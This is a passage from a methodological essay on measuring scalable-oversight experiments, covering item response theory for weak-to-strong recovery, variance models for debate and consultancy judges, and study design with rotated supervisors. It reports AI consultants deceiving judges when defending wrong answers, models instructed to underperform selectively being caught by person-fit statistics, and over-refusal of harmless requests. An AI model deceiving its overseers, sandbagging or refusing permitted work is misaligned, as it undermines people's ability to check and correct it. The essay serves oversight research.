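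Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is the question's difficulty, the ability at which a model has an even chance of answering correctly. The discrimination $a_i$ is how sharply the probability rises around that point. The supervisor, student and ceiling model each get an ability, and recovery becomes

$$\frac{\theta_S-\theta_W}{\theta_C-\theta_W}$$

The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. This doesn't affect the recovery ratio, because shifting the scale cancels in the subtractions and stretching it cancels in the division. Suppose the weak supervisor, the student and the strong ceiling have abilities of 0, 1 and 2, and every question has a discrimination of 1. Recovery is then 0.5. If we double every ability and question difficulty and halve every discrimination, the predicted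 chance of each correct answer stays the same, and recovery is still 0.5.

| Difficulty of all questions | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 88% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 12% | 27% | 50% | 0.39 |

The same three models have a much higher PGR on the easy test than on the hard one. Some of the variation in PGR between tasks could therefore come from question difficulty. On yes-or-no tasks, the formula also needs a minimum probability of a correct answer of about 0.5 to allow for guessing.

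Three models are far too few to estimate the difficulty of hundreds of questions. Experimenters could instead estimate the difficulties and discriminations from many other models' answers, then hold them fixed while estimating the three abilities. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Even with that many models, the estimates were unstable at first. On one benchmark, the 25 questions that discriminated most among one half of the models kept only 28 per cent of their estimated discrimination among the other half. Adding prior distributions, which discourage extreme estimates, raised this to 68 per cent.

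The ability scale corrects for test difficulty but not for poor elicitation. If a bad learning rate lowers the ceiling model's score, it also lowers $\theta_C$, and recovery still looks too high.

### When one ability is not enough

The two-parameter model assumes that a language model with higher ability is more likely to be right on each question. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample from BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two 70-billion-parameter models differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, but one did better on questions about the order of adjectives and the other on logical deduction.

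Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor fitted the data poorly and explained 47 per cent of the variance between models' abilities on the eight safety benchmarks, while three factors explained 77 per cent. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a single safety ability would combine behaviours where doing better on one tends to mean doing worse on the other.

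*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that a single ability may be enough to describe language models, because they all learned mainly by predicting internet text. This is more plausible for knowledge tests than for safety behaviour, which depends heavily on later training. It is also doubtful for weak-to-strong students, whose later training deliberately includes another model's mistakes.

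A student that has learned to answer long questions wrongly may get hard short questions right and easy long ones wrong. Question difficulties estimated from ordinary models would then be wrong for this student. Its errors would also match its supervisor's more often than expected from their abilities, as if one exam candidate had copied from another. The usual standard errors are calculated on the assumption that there is no such extra agreement.

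Person-fit statistics can reveal such patterns by measuring how unlikely a model's set of right and wrong answers is, given its ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one to detect models told to be extra cautious on only some questions. It caught at least 80 per cent of these cases, at a threshold that also flagged 10 per cent of ordinary models.

Experimenters can also add terms for the suspected pattern to the statistical model. Luo and colleagues estimated how much better or worse each model did on questions with a particular correct answer, such as "yes" or "no". Two of the models differed by 14 correct answers, and removing this effect from their scores moved them hundreds of places in opposite directions in a ranking of 1,348. If a student learned from a harsh supervisor to answer "no" too often, a similar term could capture that habit. If the pattern concerns question length,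 experimenters can estimate separate abilities for long and short questions. Recovery then has two values, and a student might recover nearly all of the gap on short questions and none of it on long ones.

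## Debate experiments, where the supervisor is a judge

Debate experiments don't train a student, so their outcome is the judge's accuracy instead of a PGR. The experimenters want to compare protocols, the rules for who argues, for which answer and in what order, so the protocol is the object of measurement, and the judge, experts and questions are facets.

### Direct answering, consultancy and debate

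In direct answering, the judge sees a question with two possible answers and picks one without help. A useful protocol should do better than this.

In standard consultancy, the judge can question a single expert, who has to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believes the expert therefore scores 50 per cent. In open consultancy, the expert chooses which answer to defend, so the same judge is right as often as the expert.

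In the version of debate that Michael and colleagues used, the judge starts by giving a probability for each of the two answers. Both debaters write an opening statement without seeing the other's, and then they take turns. Each turn has at most 750 characters, of which 250 can be quotations from the story. After every round, the judge updates the probabilities and decides whether to stop. The judge's score is

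$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where *p* is the final probability given to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50 per cent and stops at once scores −1. The average score was −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 in consultancies with people, so the average judge would have scored better by ignoring the human consultant.

### The first studies

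Michael and colleagues had 19 people serve as both debaters and judges, in 413 sessions. Judges were right in 84 per cent of human debates and 74 per cent of human consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies, with no clear difference between the two.

The consultancy averages combine sessions where the consultant argued for the right answer with sessions where the consultant argued for the wrong one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. GPT-4 was far less convincing than the humans when it defended the wrong answer. Judges were right in 87 per cent of those sessions, but in only 74 per cent of the sessions where it defended the right answer.

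Michael and colleagues also fitted a variance model to the verdicts to check their main result. The model gives each judge a general skill level and a separate deviation from it for every setting except human debate, which is the reference. On the log-odds scale, general skill had a variance of 0.2, and the deviations had variances of 0.3 in human consultancy, 0.6 in AI debate and 2.8 in AI consultancy. These figures imply that a judge one standard deviation below average would be right in 79 per cent of human debates, and a judge one above in 90 per cent. In AI consultancy, the corresponding figures are 52 and 97 per cent. The estimate of 2.8 suggests that some people are much better than others at questioning a chatbot, though it comes from only 76 sessions.

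Kenton and colleagues replaced the human judges with four language models, which judged up to nine tasks of 128 questions each. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the expert, and as consultant it argued both sides of every question in separate sessions. Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks. Whether debate also beat direct answering depended on the judge, at least on the text tasks where judge and experts had the same information, so an average over the judges would hide these differences. GPT-3.5 did better with debate, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better answering directly, as did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself.

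### Debate helps some judges and not others

Elasky and colleagues found a similar split in 2026 with newer models. In their debates, a critic assesses the proposer's solution, while in their consultancy the proposer defends the solution without a critic. They scored the judge's verdicts with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. The table also shows how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the solution itself instead of relying on what the experts wrote.

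| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Verdicts with a check: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

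The average gain is a moderate 9 points, but none of the five pairings had a gain within 5 points of that. If we treat them as a random sample of possible pairings, the 95 per cent interval for the average runs from −0.6 to 18.5, even though each of the three large gains is statistically significant on its own. Adding more questions would barely narrow this interval, because most of the variation is between pairings.

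Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to check. Where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's. In the other pairings, the critic was no better than the unaided judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the later rebuttals left 94 to 99 per cent of verdicts unchanged in the pairings where debate helped.

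These results can't show which condition matters more, because both held in three pairings and both failed in the other two. The judge and the debater also change together across pairings. To separate their effects, experimenters could have gpt-oss-20B judge the debates of Qwen3.5-122B, and the reverse. The gain also depends on the prompt. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

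A cooperative alternative to debate shows the opposite pattern, with the weakest judges gaining most. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two expert models answer hard questions independently and kept those that exactly one got right. In debate, each expert then defended its answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the experts looked for the crux, the step or premise they disagreed about, and either could adopt the other's answer. Across two judges, two pairs of experts and three datasets, the judge's accuracy averaged 62.1 per cent with disagreement resolution and 49.2 per cent with debate.

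Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, added a third judge, and ranked the three judges on each dataset by unaided accuracy. Disagreement resolution scored 6.3 points higher than debate with the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points lower with the two stronger tiers. These differences average −0.1 points, which on its own would suggest that the protocols are equally good.

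The tiers are rough, since the weakest judge can be a different model on each dataset. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B differed by only two correct answers out of 126 when unaided. But an interaction of this kind is easy to explain, because disagreement resolution leaves little for the judge to do. The experts nearly always ended up agreeing, and in those cases GPT-4o-mini adopted their answer 605 times out of 607. In the main comparison, the accuracy of disagreement resolution never differed by more than 3.7 points between the two judges, while debate's differed by up to 22.4. Since disagreement resolution hardly depends on the judge, it will compare best with debate when the judge is bad at judging debates.

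The choice of experts mattered even more than the choice of judge. The average gain over debate was 4.3 points with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and 21.3 points with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Some of that difference could arise because each pair of experts disagreed about different questions.

### Judges who already trust the model

Judges in these experiments usually start without knowing which answer the stronger model prefers, but in practice people often see an AI system's answer first and expect it to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 people that a language model was correct most of the time and gave each four questions on law, medicine or the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The model's own answer was right on three of the four. Everyone could chat with the model, and half first read its arguments for both answers.

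After the chat, participants were right 71 per cent of the time, less often than if they had accepted the model's answer every time (75 per cent). Reading both arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but participants who read them moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues found this last result in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

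An average over judges would have shown no benefit from the arguments. That average depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose that reading both arguments raises accuracy by 16 points when the model is wrong and lowers it by 4 when the model is right. The overall effect is +1 point if the model is right 75 per cent of the time, but −3 points if it is right 95 per cent of the time. Someone who mainly wants to catch the rare errors of a good model might still prefer the protocol despite its negative average.

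Looking things up may not remove the bias. In a second study, participants searched the web to check a model's answers and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

### A variance model for verdicts

These results suggest a model with terms for the protocol *p*, the judge *j*, the question *i* and the side argued *s*. If P is the probability of a correct verdict, then

$$\log\frac{P_{pjis}}{1-P_{pjis}} = \mu + \nu_p + \nu_j + \nu_i + \nu_s + \nu_{pj} + \nu_{pi} + \nu_{ps} + \nu_{js} + \dots$$

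The dots stand for the remaining interactions. The main effects are the protocol's general benefit, the judge's skill, the question's easiness and the difference between hearing the right answer defended and hearing the wrong one defended. The averages above do not show the protocol-by-judge interaction $\nu_{pj}$. As with Anand's judges, adding questions does not reduce it.

The judge-by-side interaction $\nu_{js}$ measures credulity. If a judge believes every expert, the judge will be right when the expert defends the right answer and wrong when the expert doesn't. Credulity resembles a rater's severity, and averaging accuracy over both sides hides it.

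Side is a fixed facet, since there are only two sides, and its meaning depends on the protocol. The side terms apply only to one-sided protocols, such as consultancy, where the consultant defends one answer, because an ordinary debate always includes both. In open debate, where one debater chooses an answer and the other must oppose it, the side can be whether that choice was right. Kenton and colleagues found that judges caught wrong choices much more often in open debate than in open consultancy, but they also rejected more right ones.

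To estimate all these terms, experimenters need the same judges to judge the same questions under every protocol, with each side argued.

| Study | Same judges under each protocol | Same questions for each judge | Side argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Partly | No | One per consultancy |
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Both, for every question |
| Elasky and colleagues | Yes, but one judge per debater | Only within a pairing | The proposer chooses |
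| Jiang and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for each pair of experts | Both, in every session |
| Recchia and colleagues | No | No | Both, for half the participants |

Kenton and colleagues' design comes closest. Its main weakness is that the main comparison uses a single expert model. Also, one of the nine tasks, which includes images, has only one judge. Jiang and colleagues' design can separate protocol, judge and question for each pair of experts, but two judges are too few to estimate a variance well. Fitting the statistical model to either design requires the individual verdicts, not just the accuracies reported in the papers.

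Michael and colleagues have released their dataset, but it is not crossed in this way. Most questions had only one or two sessions in any given setting, so a hard question is difficult to distinguish from a poor judge. Their model leaves out questions and sides. In Recchia and colleagues' study, each person used only one protocol, so the protocol-by-judge interaction can't be estimated. Some of their models with effects for both people and questions failed to converge, which is unsurprising with four answers per person.

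### Scores that replace judge accuracy

Judge accuracy has a more basic problem when experts choose their own side. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a protocol in which the judge believes whatever the expert chooses to argue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer over 90 per cent of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so the judge would be right just as often without providing any oversight. Disagreement resolution is open to a similar objection, because the judge almost always accepts what the experts agree on. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts generally follow instructions and reason reliably.

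Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues instead measure how much better an expert does by telling the truth. Their agent score difference is

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_T - \log p_F$$

Here $p_T$ is the probability the judge gives to the right answer when the expert argues for it, and $p_F$ is the probability the judge gives to the wrong answer when the expert argues for it. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.29. A judge who believes everything has $p_T = p_F = 1$ and a score of zero.

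The experiment used a quadratic version of the score, which simplifies to $2(p_T - p_F)$ and has a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on its format. The judge's unaided opinion scored 1.24, and a single argument with no questions scored 1.23. Consultancy, in which the judge questions a lone expert, scored only 0.28 to 0.37. Allowing questions apparently made the judge easier to mislead.

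If the expert argues each side equally often, the judge's average probability for the right answer is ½ + ASD/4, or about 0.85 for debate and 0.58 for consultancy, so the quadratic score would rank protocols in the same order as that average. The score's advantage is that an expert's honesty can't inflate it, because it always gives the two sides equal weight. It still depends on the judge, and the experiment had 100 questions and only one judge, GPT-4o-mini, so it can't show whether the ranking would hold with a different judge.

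Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, replace the average over judges with a curve. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent, and give each model an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. The overseer's chance of winning is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

where $E_G$ is the overseer's rating and $E_H$ the opponent's. A 400-point advantage means odds of 10 to 1. They then plot these ratings against the models' general ability, for which they use ratings from Chatbot Arena. In debate, the judge's rating rose with general ability while the debaters' stayed flat, so a better judge did better against any debater.

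Engels and colleagues use the curves to estimate how often oversight would succeed at a given gap in general ability. They allow intermediate models to cover the gap in several steps, all of which must succeed. At a gap of 400 points, the estimate is 51.7 per cent for debate and between 9 and 14 per cent for three other games, such as finding a hidden flaw in code. Debate's lead is mostly an artefact of scoring, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while guessing almost never wins the other games.

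Every judge in the debate game faced every debater, so those two facets are crossed. But each dataset had only 20 questions, so the choice of questions could affect all the ratings. The Elo formula is a Rasch model in different units, with one number per judge and one per debater. It can describe a benefit that grows steadily with the judge's ability, but it has no term for how well a particular judge suits a particular debater.

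Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that such a term matters, and that general ability may be the wrong measure of the gap. Working alone on the programming problems, Qwen3.5-122B solved 8.5 percentage points more than its judge did, and gpt-oss-120B solved 8.7 points more than its judge did. Debate improved the verdicts by 14.0 points in the Qwen pairing but by only 1.4 points in the gpt-oss pairing.

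## How many supervisors, tasks and runs an experiment needs

If a result changes with the judge, the supervisor or the task, experimenters need several of each before they can call it general. In weak-to-strong training, every combination of supervisor and task requires training another student, so experimenters with a fixed budget must choose between more supervisors, more tasks and repeated runs. They can use a D-study to compare these options before the main training starts.

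### A D-study on training methods

Suppose experimenters want to rank training methods, such as plain fine-tuning and the confidence loss, by the accuracy of the students trained with them. The method is then the object of measurement. In this invented example, a G-study gives the following variance components, in squared percentage points.

| Source | Variance | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
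| Method | 4 | Real differences between methods, averaged over supervisors and tasks |
| Method by supervisor | 6 | Methods that suit some supervisors better than others |
| Method by task | 9 | Methods that suit some tasks better than others |
| Method by supervisor by task | 3 | Peculiarities of one combination |
| Residual | 4 | Chance differences between runs |

If every method trains a student on every combination of $n_w$ supervisors and $n_t$ tasks, with $n_r$ runs each, the relative error variance is

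$$\frac{6}{n_w} + \frac{9}{n_t} + \frac{3}{n_w n_t} + \frac{4}{n_w n_t n_r}$$

The generalizability coefficient is 4 divided by the sum of 4 and this error.

| Supervisors, tasks, runs | Students per method | Relative error variance | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 22, 1 | 22 | 6 + 0.41 + 0.14 + 0.18 = 6.73 | 4/10.73 = 0.37 |
| 5, 5, 1 | 25 | 1.2 + 1.8 + 0.12 + 0.16 = 3.28 | 4/7.28 = 0.55 |
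| 5, 5, 4 | 100 | 1.2 + 1.8 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 3.16 | 4/7.16 = 0.56 |
| 10, 10, 1 | 100 | 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.03 + 0.04 = 1.57 | 4/5.57 = 0.72 |

With one supervisor, the method-by-supervisor interaction contributes 6 of the 6.73 points of error variance. Adding tasks or runs does not reduce it, so the coefficient cannot exceed 4/(4 + 6) = 0.40 however many of each are used. Five supervisors and five tasks give a higher coefficient with almost the same number of students. A single task would be even worse than a single supervisor, because it would limit the coefficient to 4/(4 + 9) = 0.31.

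Repeated runs add little here. Training four students on each of 25 combinations raises the coefficient from 0.55 to 0.56, while training one student on each of 100 combinations raises it to 0.72. A new combination averages out chance differences as well as a repeat does, and it also averages out some of the interactions. Repeats are still needed to estimate the residual, and they may be the only option when no more tasks with known answers are available.

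A coefficient of 0.80, a common target, would take about 13 supervisors and 18 tasks, or 234 students per method. Few teams could afford to train that many large models. A narrower claim needs much less data. If the experimenters only want to know which method works best with their one supervisor, the method-by-supervisor variance counts as a real difference, and the first design has a coefficient of 10/10.73 = 0.93.

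### The single-judge limit in real data

Anand measured the corresponding limit for AI judges on four sets of questions. Three came from public chatbot benchmarks, and Anand built the fourth by keeping questions on which systems' scores differed widely. The table gives the highest coefficient that one judge could reach with unlimited questions, and the number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.80 with 30 questions and three repeats.

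| Questions | Limit, nine judges | Limit, six current judges | Judges needed, from the nine | Judges needed, from the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Screened set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

Leaving out three of the nine judges, including the weak and outdated ones, raises every limit. Deciding which supervisors are acceptable would be a bigger problem in a weak-to-strong experiment, because its supervisors are weak on purpose and may differ more than current judges do.

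Near the limit, adding questions raises the coefficient very little. With MT-Bench's own scoring instructions, reaching 0.75 took either two judges and 30 questions or one judge and 77. Reaching 0.78 took either three judges and 30 questions or one judge and 209. One judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of questions.

Changing the scoring procedure can help more than adding judges. On matched data, replacing a generic rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, ten-point scale and reference answers raised the limit from 0.623 to 0.798 and reduced the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. Pairwise comparison had an even higher limit, 0.986, but that estimate comes from only 11 systems. Pairwise comparison also favored the answer shown first by 8.6 points, which is more than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published win-rate comparisons. Showing each pair in both orders balances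 out that advantage.

### Minimum detectable differences

A generalizability coefficient depends on how much the methods in the study happen to differ. Anand therefore prefers to report the minimum detectable difference, the smallest gap between two systems that would be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level:

$$\text{MDD} = 1.96\sqrt{2\,\sigma^2(\delta)}$$

Here $\sigma^2(\delta)$ is the relative error variance, and the 2 appears because both systems' averages contain error. The formula doesn't include the variance between systems, which is the hardest component to estimate. In Anand's data, that component was estimated from 42 systems and its interval was wider than the estimate, while the interval for the minimum detectable difference extended only about 7 per cent either side of its estimate.

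In the invented example, the minimum detectable difference is 7.2 percentage points with one supervisor and 22 tasks, 5.0 with five supervisors and five tasks, and 3.5 with ten of each. If two methods share supervisor and ceiling scores, and those scores are 20 points apart, a 5.0-point difference in accuracy is a difference of 0.25 in PGR. An experiment with five supervisors and five tasks therefore could not distinguish a method with a PGR of 0.5 from one with 0.7.

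The method component of 4 means that the methods' true averages have a standard deviation of 2 points, so only about 1 pair of methods in 13 would truly differ by 5 points or more. A true difference of exactly 5.0 points would reach significance only half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured difference as to enlarge it. An 80 per cent chance of detection requires a multiplier of 2.80 instead of 1.96, which raises the true difference needed from 5.0 to 7.2 points.

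Many such calculations consider only the variation between seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that each method needs 16 seeds to detect a difference of 5 points with reasonable power, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. These figures imply a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of seeds needed. But extra seeds would not reduce the variation caused by interactions with supervisors and tasks.

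Published improvements are often smaller than the minimum detectable difference. Anand found 17 papers reporting improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points on a five-point scale. With one judge and the benchmark's usual 80 questions, the minimum detectable difference is 0.54, and none of the 17 reached it. That threshold may be too high for these papers. Anand's systems ranged from 2024 models to current ones, whereas a paper often compares two versions of the same model, which a judge probably favours or penalises in similar ways. The interaction between judge and system would then be smaller, and so would the minimum detectable difference. The same could be true of two training methods applied to the same strong model, which is a good reason to estimate the interaction instead of borrowing it from judge studies.

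### Rotating supervisors to reduce the cost

Much of the compute for crossed training depends on how many students the experimenters train, and a design with five supervisors and five tasks needs only three more students per method than a design with one supervisor and 22 tasks. The crossed design also needs fewer ceiling models, because each task needs only one. With four methods, it takes 100 students and 5 ceiling models, or 105 large training runs, while the single-supervisor design takes 88 students and 22 ceiling models, or 110 runs. Each supervisor must also be trained separately for each task, but supervisors are small, so this takes little compute.

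Experimenters can do better still if they don't insist on full crossing. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, have AI judges take turns. They compare three ways of spending a fixed number of judge calls, *B* for each of *n* questions, when there are *K* judges. All judges can score every reply, a randomly chosen judge can score each reply, or the judges can rotate. Apart from the variance between questions, which is the same for all three, the variances of a model's average score are

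$$\frac{K\sigma^2_\beta + \sigma^2_\varepsilon}{nB}, \qquad \frac{\sigma^2_\beta + \sigma^2_\gamma + \sigma^2_\varepsilon}{nB}, \qquad \frac{\sigma^2_\beta + \sigma^2_\varepsilon}{nB}$$

The variance between a model's replies to the same question is $\sigma^2_\beta$, the variance between the judges' average scores for that model is $\sigma^2_\gamma$, and the remaining variance is $\sigma^2_\varepsilon$. Having all five judges score each reply uses calls that could have gone to new replies. With randomly chosen judges, some score more often than others by chance. Rotating the judges avoids both problems. For GPT-5.2's replies to MT-Bench questions, the numerators are 0.94 with all the judges, 0.98 with random judges and 0.64 with rotation.

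Zhu and colleagues also ranked five models repeatedly on random subsets of the data. With five calls per question, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about the best model 51 per cent of the time. The disagreement rate was 33 per cent with random judges, 27 per cent with all judges scoring each reply and 20 per cent with rotation. With 50 calls per question, it fell to 0.2 per cent with rotation but was still about half with a single judge. On MindEval, a benchmark of simulated therapy sessions, all three multi-judge methods picked the full panel's winner every time.

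The same idea works for supervisors. Suppose each of the five supervisors in the invented example labels 4 of 20 tasks, and every method trains one student per task on those labels. The relative error variance is

$$\frac{6}{5} + \frac{9}{20} + \frac{3}{20} + \frac{4}{20} = 2.0$$

The coefficient is 4/6 = 0.67 and the minimum detectable difference is 3.9 points. Both are much better than with five supervisors crossed with five tasks, and rotation needs only 20 students per method instead of 25. Rotation does better because every student adds a new task.

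On any given task, all methods must have the same supervisor, or differences between supervisors will distort the comparison. The experimenters should also assign supervisors to tasks at random. If one supervisor labelled all the ethics tasks, a method that did badly on ethics would seem to be a poor match for that supervisor. With rotation, each task has one supervisor and one run, so the experimenters can't separate the method-by-task interaction from the three-way interaction and chance. Full crossing with repeats is therefore better for estimating the variance components. Once the experimenters have rough estimates, rotation is better for comparing methods.

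In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, rotation completely cancels the differences between judges because the target is the average of the same five judges. If the five supervisors are instead a sample of many possible supervisors, the 6/5 term remains in the error. Rotation also does not remove a bias that all the supervisors share.

Partial crossing is a compromise between rotation and full crossing. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of creativity, two of three AI judges rated each of 92,080 answers. Every judge shared answers with both of the others, so a Bayesian rating model could estimate the judges' severity on one scale. Experimenters could likewise have two of five supervisors label each task. However, *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* notes that incomplete ratings generally make estimates less accurate.

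### Estimating components from a few supervisors

A D-study is only as accurate as its estimated variance components, and a handful of supervisors is too few to estimate a variance precisely. *Fixed or random?*, a simulation study in ecology, cites recommended minimums of 5 to 8 groups in ecology, 10 to 20 in psychology and 30 to 50 in sociology, and finds these thresholds arbitrary. *Reliability test of a smartphone-based measurement tool*, a study of ratings of trainee surgeons, follows a guideline of at least 400 subjects for a G-study, which is more supervisors than any oversight experiment will use to train students.

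The uncertainty is easy to calculate in simple cases. With four methods and five supervisors, the mean square for the method-by-supervisor interaction has 3 × 4 = 12 degrees of freedom, and its true value could plausibly be between 0.5 and 2.7 times the estimate. With two supervisors, it has 3 degrees of freedom, and the range widens to between about 0.3 and 14 times the estimate.

Even a rough estimate can be enough to choose a design. If the method-by-supervisor component were 3 instead of 6, the coefficients would be 0.52 for one supervisor with 22 tasks and 0.60 for five supervisors crossed with five tasks. If it were 16, they would be 0.19 and 0.43. The crossed design is better in both cases, although its coefficient is too uncertain to report to two decimal places.

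Having few supervisors also affects comparisons between methods less than it affects estimates of the variance components. In the simulations in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects* (Gomes, 2022), having fewer than five groups hardly changed the estimates of the effects that researchers usually care about, or their uncertainty. This is encouraging, provided the software does not set the interaction to zero. The multiplier of 1.96 in the minimum detectable difference is also too small for such samples. With five supervisors, it could need to be as high as 2.78, which would raise the minimum detectable difference from 5.0 to 7.1 points.

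A pilot study can supply the first estimates. Messing recommends a small crossed pilot that varies everything likely to change in practice, followed by a D-study to decide what to increase. On the AILuminate safety benchmark, using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each reduced the projected standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and three judges, with eight runs of each combination, would have reduced it by only another 5 per cent, at 120 times the original cost.

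For retraining noise, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten pilot seeds. The experimenters estimate the standard deviation *s* of the difference between two methods that share each seed, and decide on the smallest difference Δ that would matter. For 80 per cent power, the number of seeds is then about

$$\frac{7.85\,s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With an *s* of 3 points and a Δ of 2, that is 18 seeds.

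Pilots that take little compute use small students, which is a particular problem in weak-to-strong research. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, based its calculation on six training runs and describes the result as accurate only to an order of magnitude. The number of seeds needed to detect the same difference fell from five to one when the training data roughly doubled. Variance components estimated from small students may therefore mislead experimenters about large ones. Adding a few runs with the large model would at least show whether the residual variance is similar.

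Bayesian estimation carries uncertainty about the variance components into the D-study. Hardy and Kim used a half-*t* prior with a scale of 2.5 for each standard deviation. They checked their estimates against restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which ranked the components in the same order. They then projected how many models and prompts they would need. *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter* (2011) recommends a closely related prior as a default and warns that the older inverse-gamma prior can distort the results.

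The scale of the prior has to suit the units of the data. Hardy and Kim's prior puts half its weight on standard deviations below 1.9, a range that covers very large effects in their standardised data. For accuracies in percentage points, the same prior would pull the estimates towards small interactions. In the invented example, the method-by-supervisor standard deviation is 2.4, which is above that range.

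### Supervisors that resemble one another

The formulas assume that each new supervisor is an independent draw from the acceptable supervisors. Language models often make the same mistakes, so five of them may provide less information than five independent supervisors would. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

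independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8 per cent of the time.

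Choosing models from different companies may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that frontier models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Mixing levels of ability worked better. Six frontier judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and adding five small open models raised this to 3.8. A second copy of one judge, retrained with another seed, added the equivalent of only 0.11 of an independent judge.

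That last result matters because retrained copies are the easiest supervisors to produce. Xu and colleagues, for example, trained five supervisor–student pairs on separate parts of a dataset of product reviews, with four seeds. This is more replication than most weak-to-strong papers have, and it shows how much the result depends on the data sample and the seed, but not how it would change with a different kind of supervisor.

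These correlations concern wrong answers, whereas the D-study needs to know whether methods interact with similar supervisors in similar ways. Suppose they do, and supervisors from one family share 2.4 of the 6 points of method-by-supervisor variance. A G-study that uses only that family would count the 2.4 as real differences between methods. With five supervisors and five tasks, it would report a coefficient of

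$$\frac{6.4}{6.4 + 0.72 + 1.8 + 0.28} = 0.70$$

If the claim is about supervisors in general, the 2.4 counts as error, and the coefficient is only 4/9.2 = 0.43. Adding more supervisors from the same family would raise the reported figure without removing the error they share.

The remedy is to sample supervisors from several families and levels of ability, with some human annotators if the claim is meant to apply to people. This can make the estimated interaction larger and the coefficient lower, but the lower coefficient would be more appropriate for a claim about weak supervision in general. In Anand's data, open-weight judges disagreed 2.17 times as much across families as within them, and mixing families did not reduce the number of judges needed.

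### What to report beside PGR

In Anand's audit of papers that compared systems using AI judges, only about 20 per cent stated whether they had repeated the evaluation, and 46 per cent reported any uncertainty at all. For a weak-to-strong paper, the following would let readers judge how far a result generalises, in addition to the three scores and an interval for the ratio:

- which supervisors and tasks the claim is meant to cover, how the experimenters chose the ones they used, and the exact model versions
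- a table of which supervisor labelled which task for which student, with the number of runs in each cell and any runs left out
- whether each repeat retrained the supervisor, the student or both, and how many times the experimenters trained the ceiling model
- the variance components with intervals, including any negative estimates, or a statement of which components the design cannot separate
- the minimum detectable difference between methods, in accuracy and in PGR, and whether it treats supervisors and tasks as fixed or random
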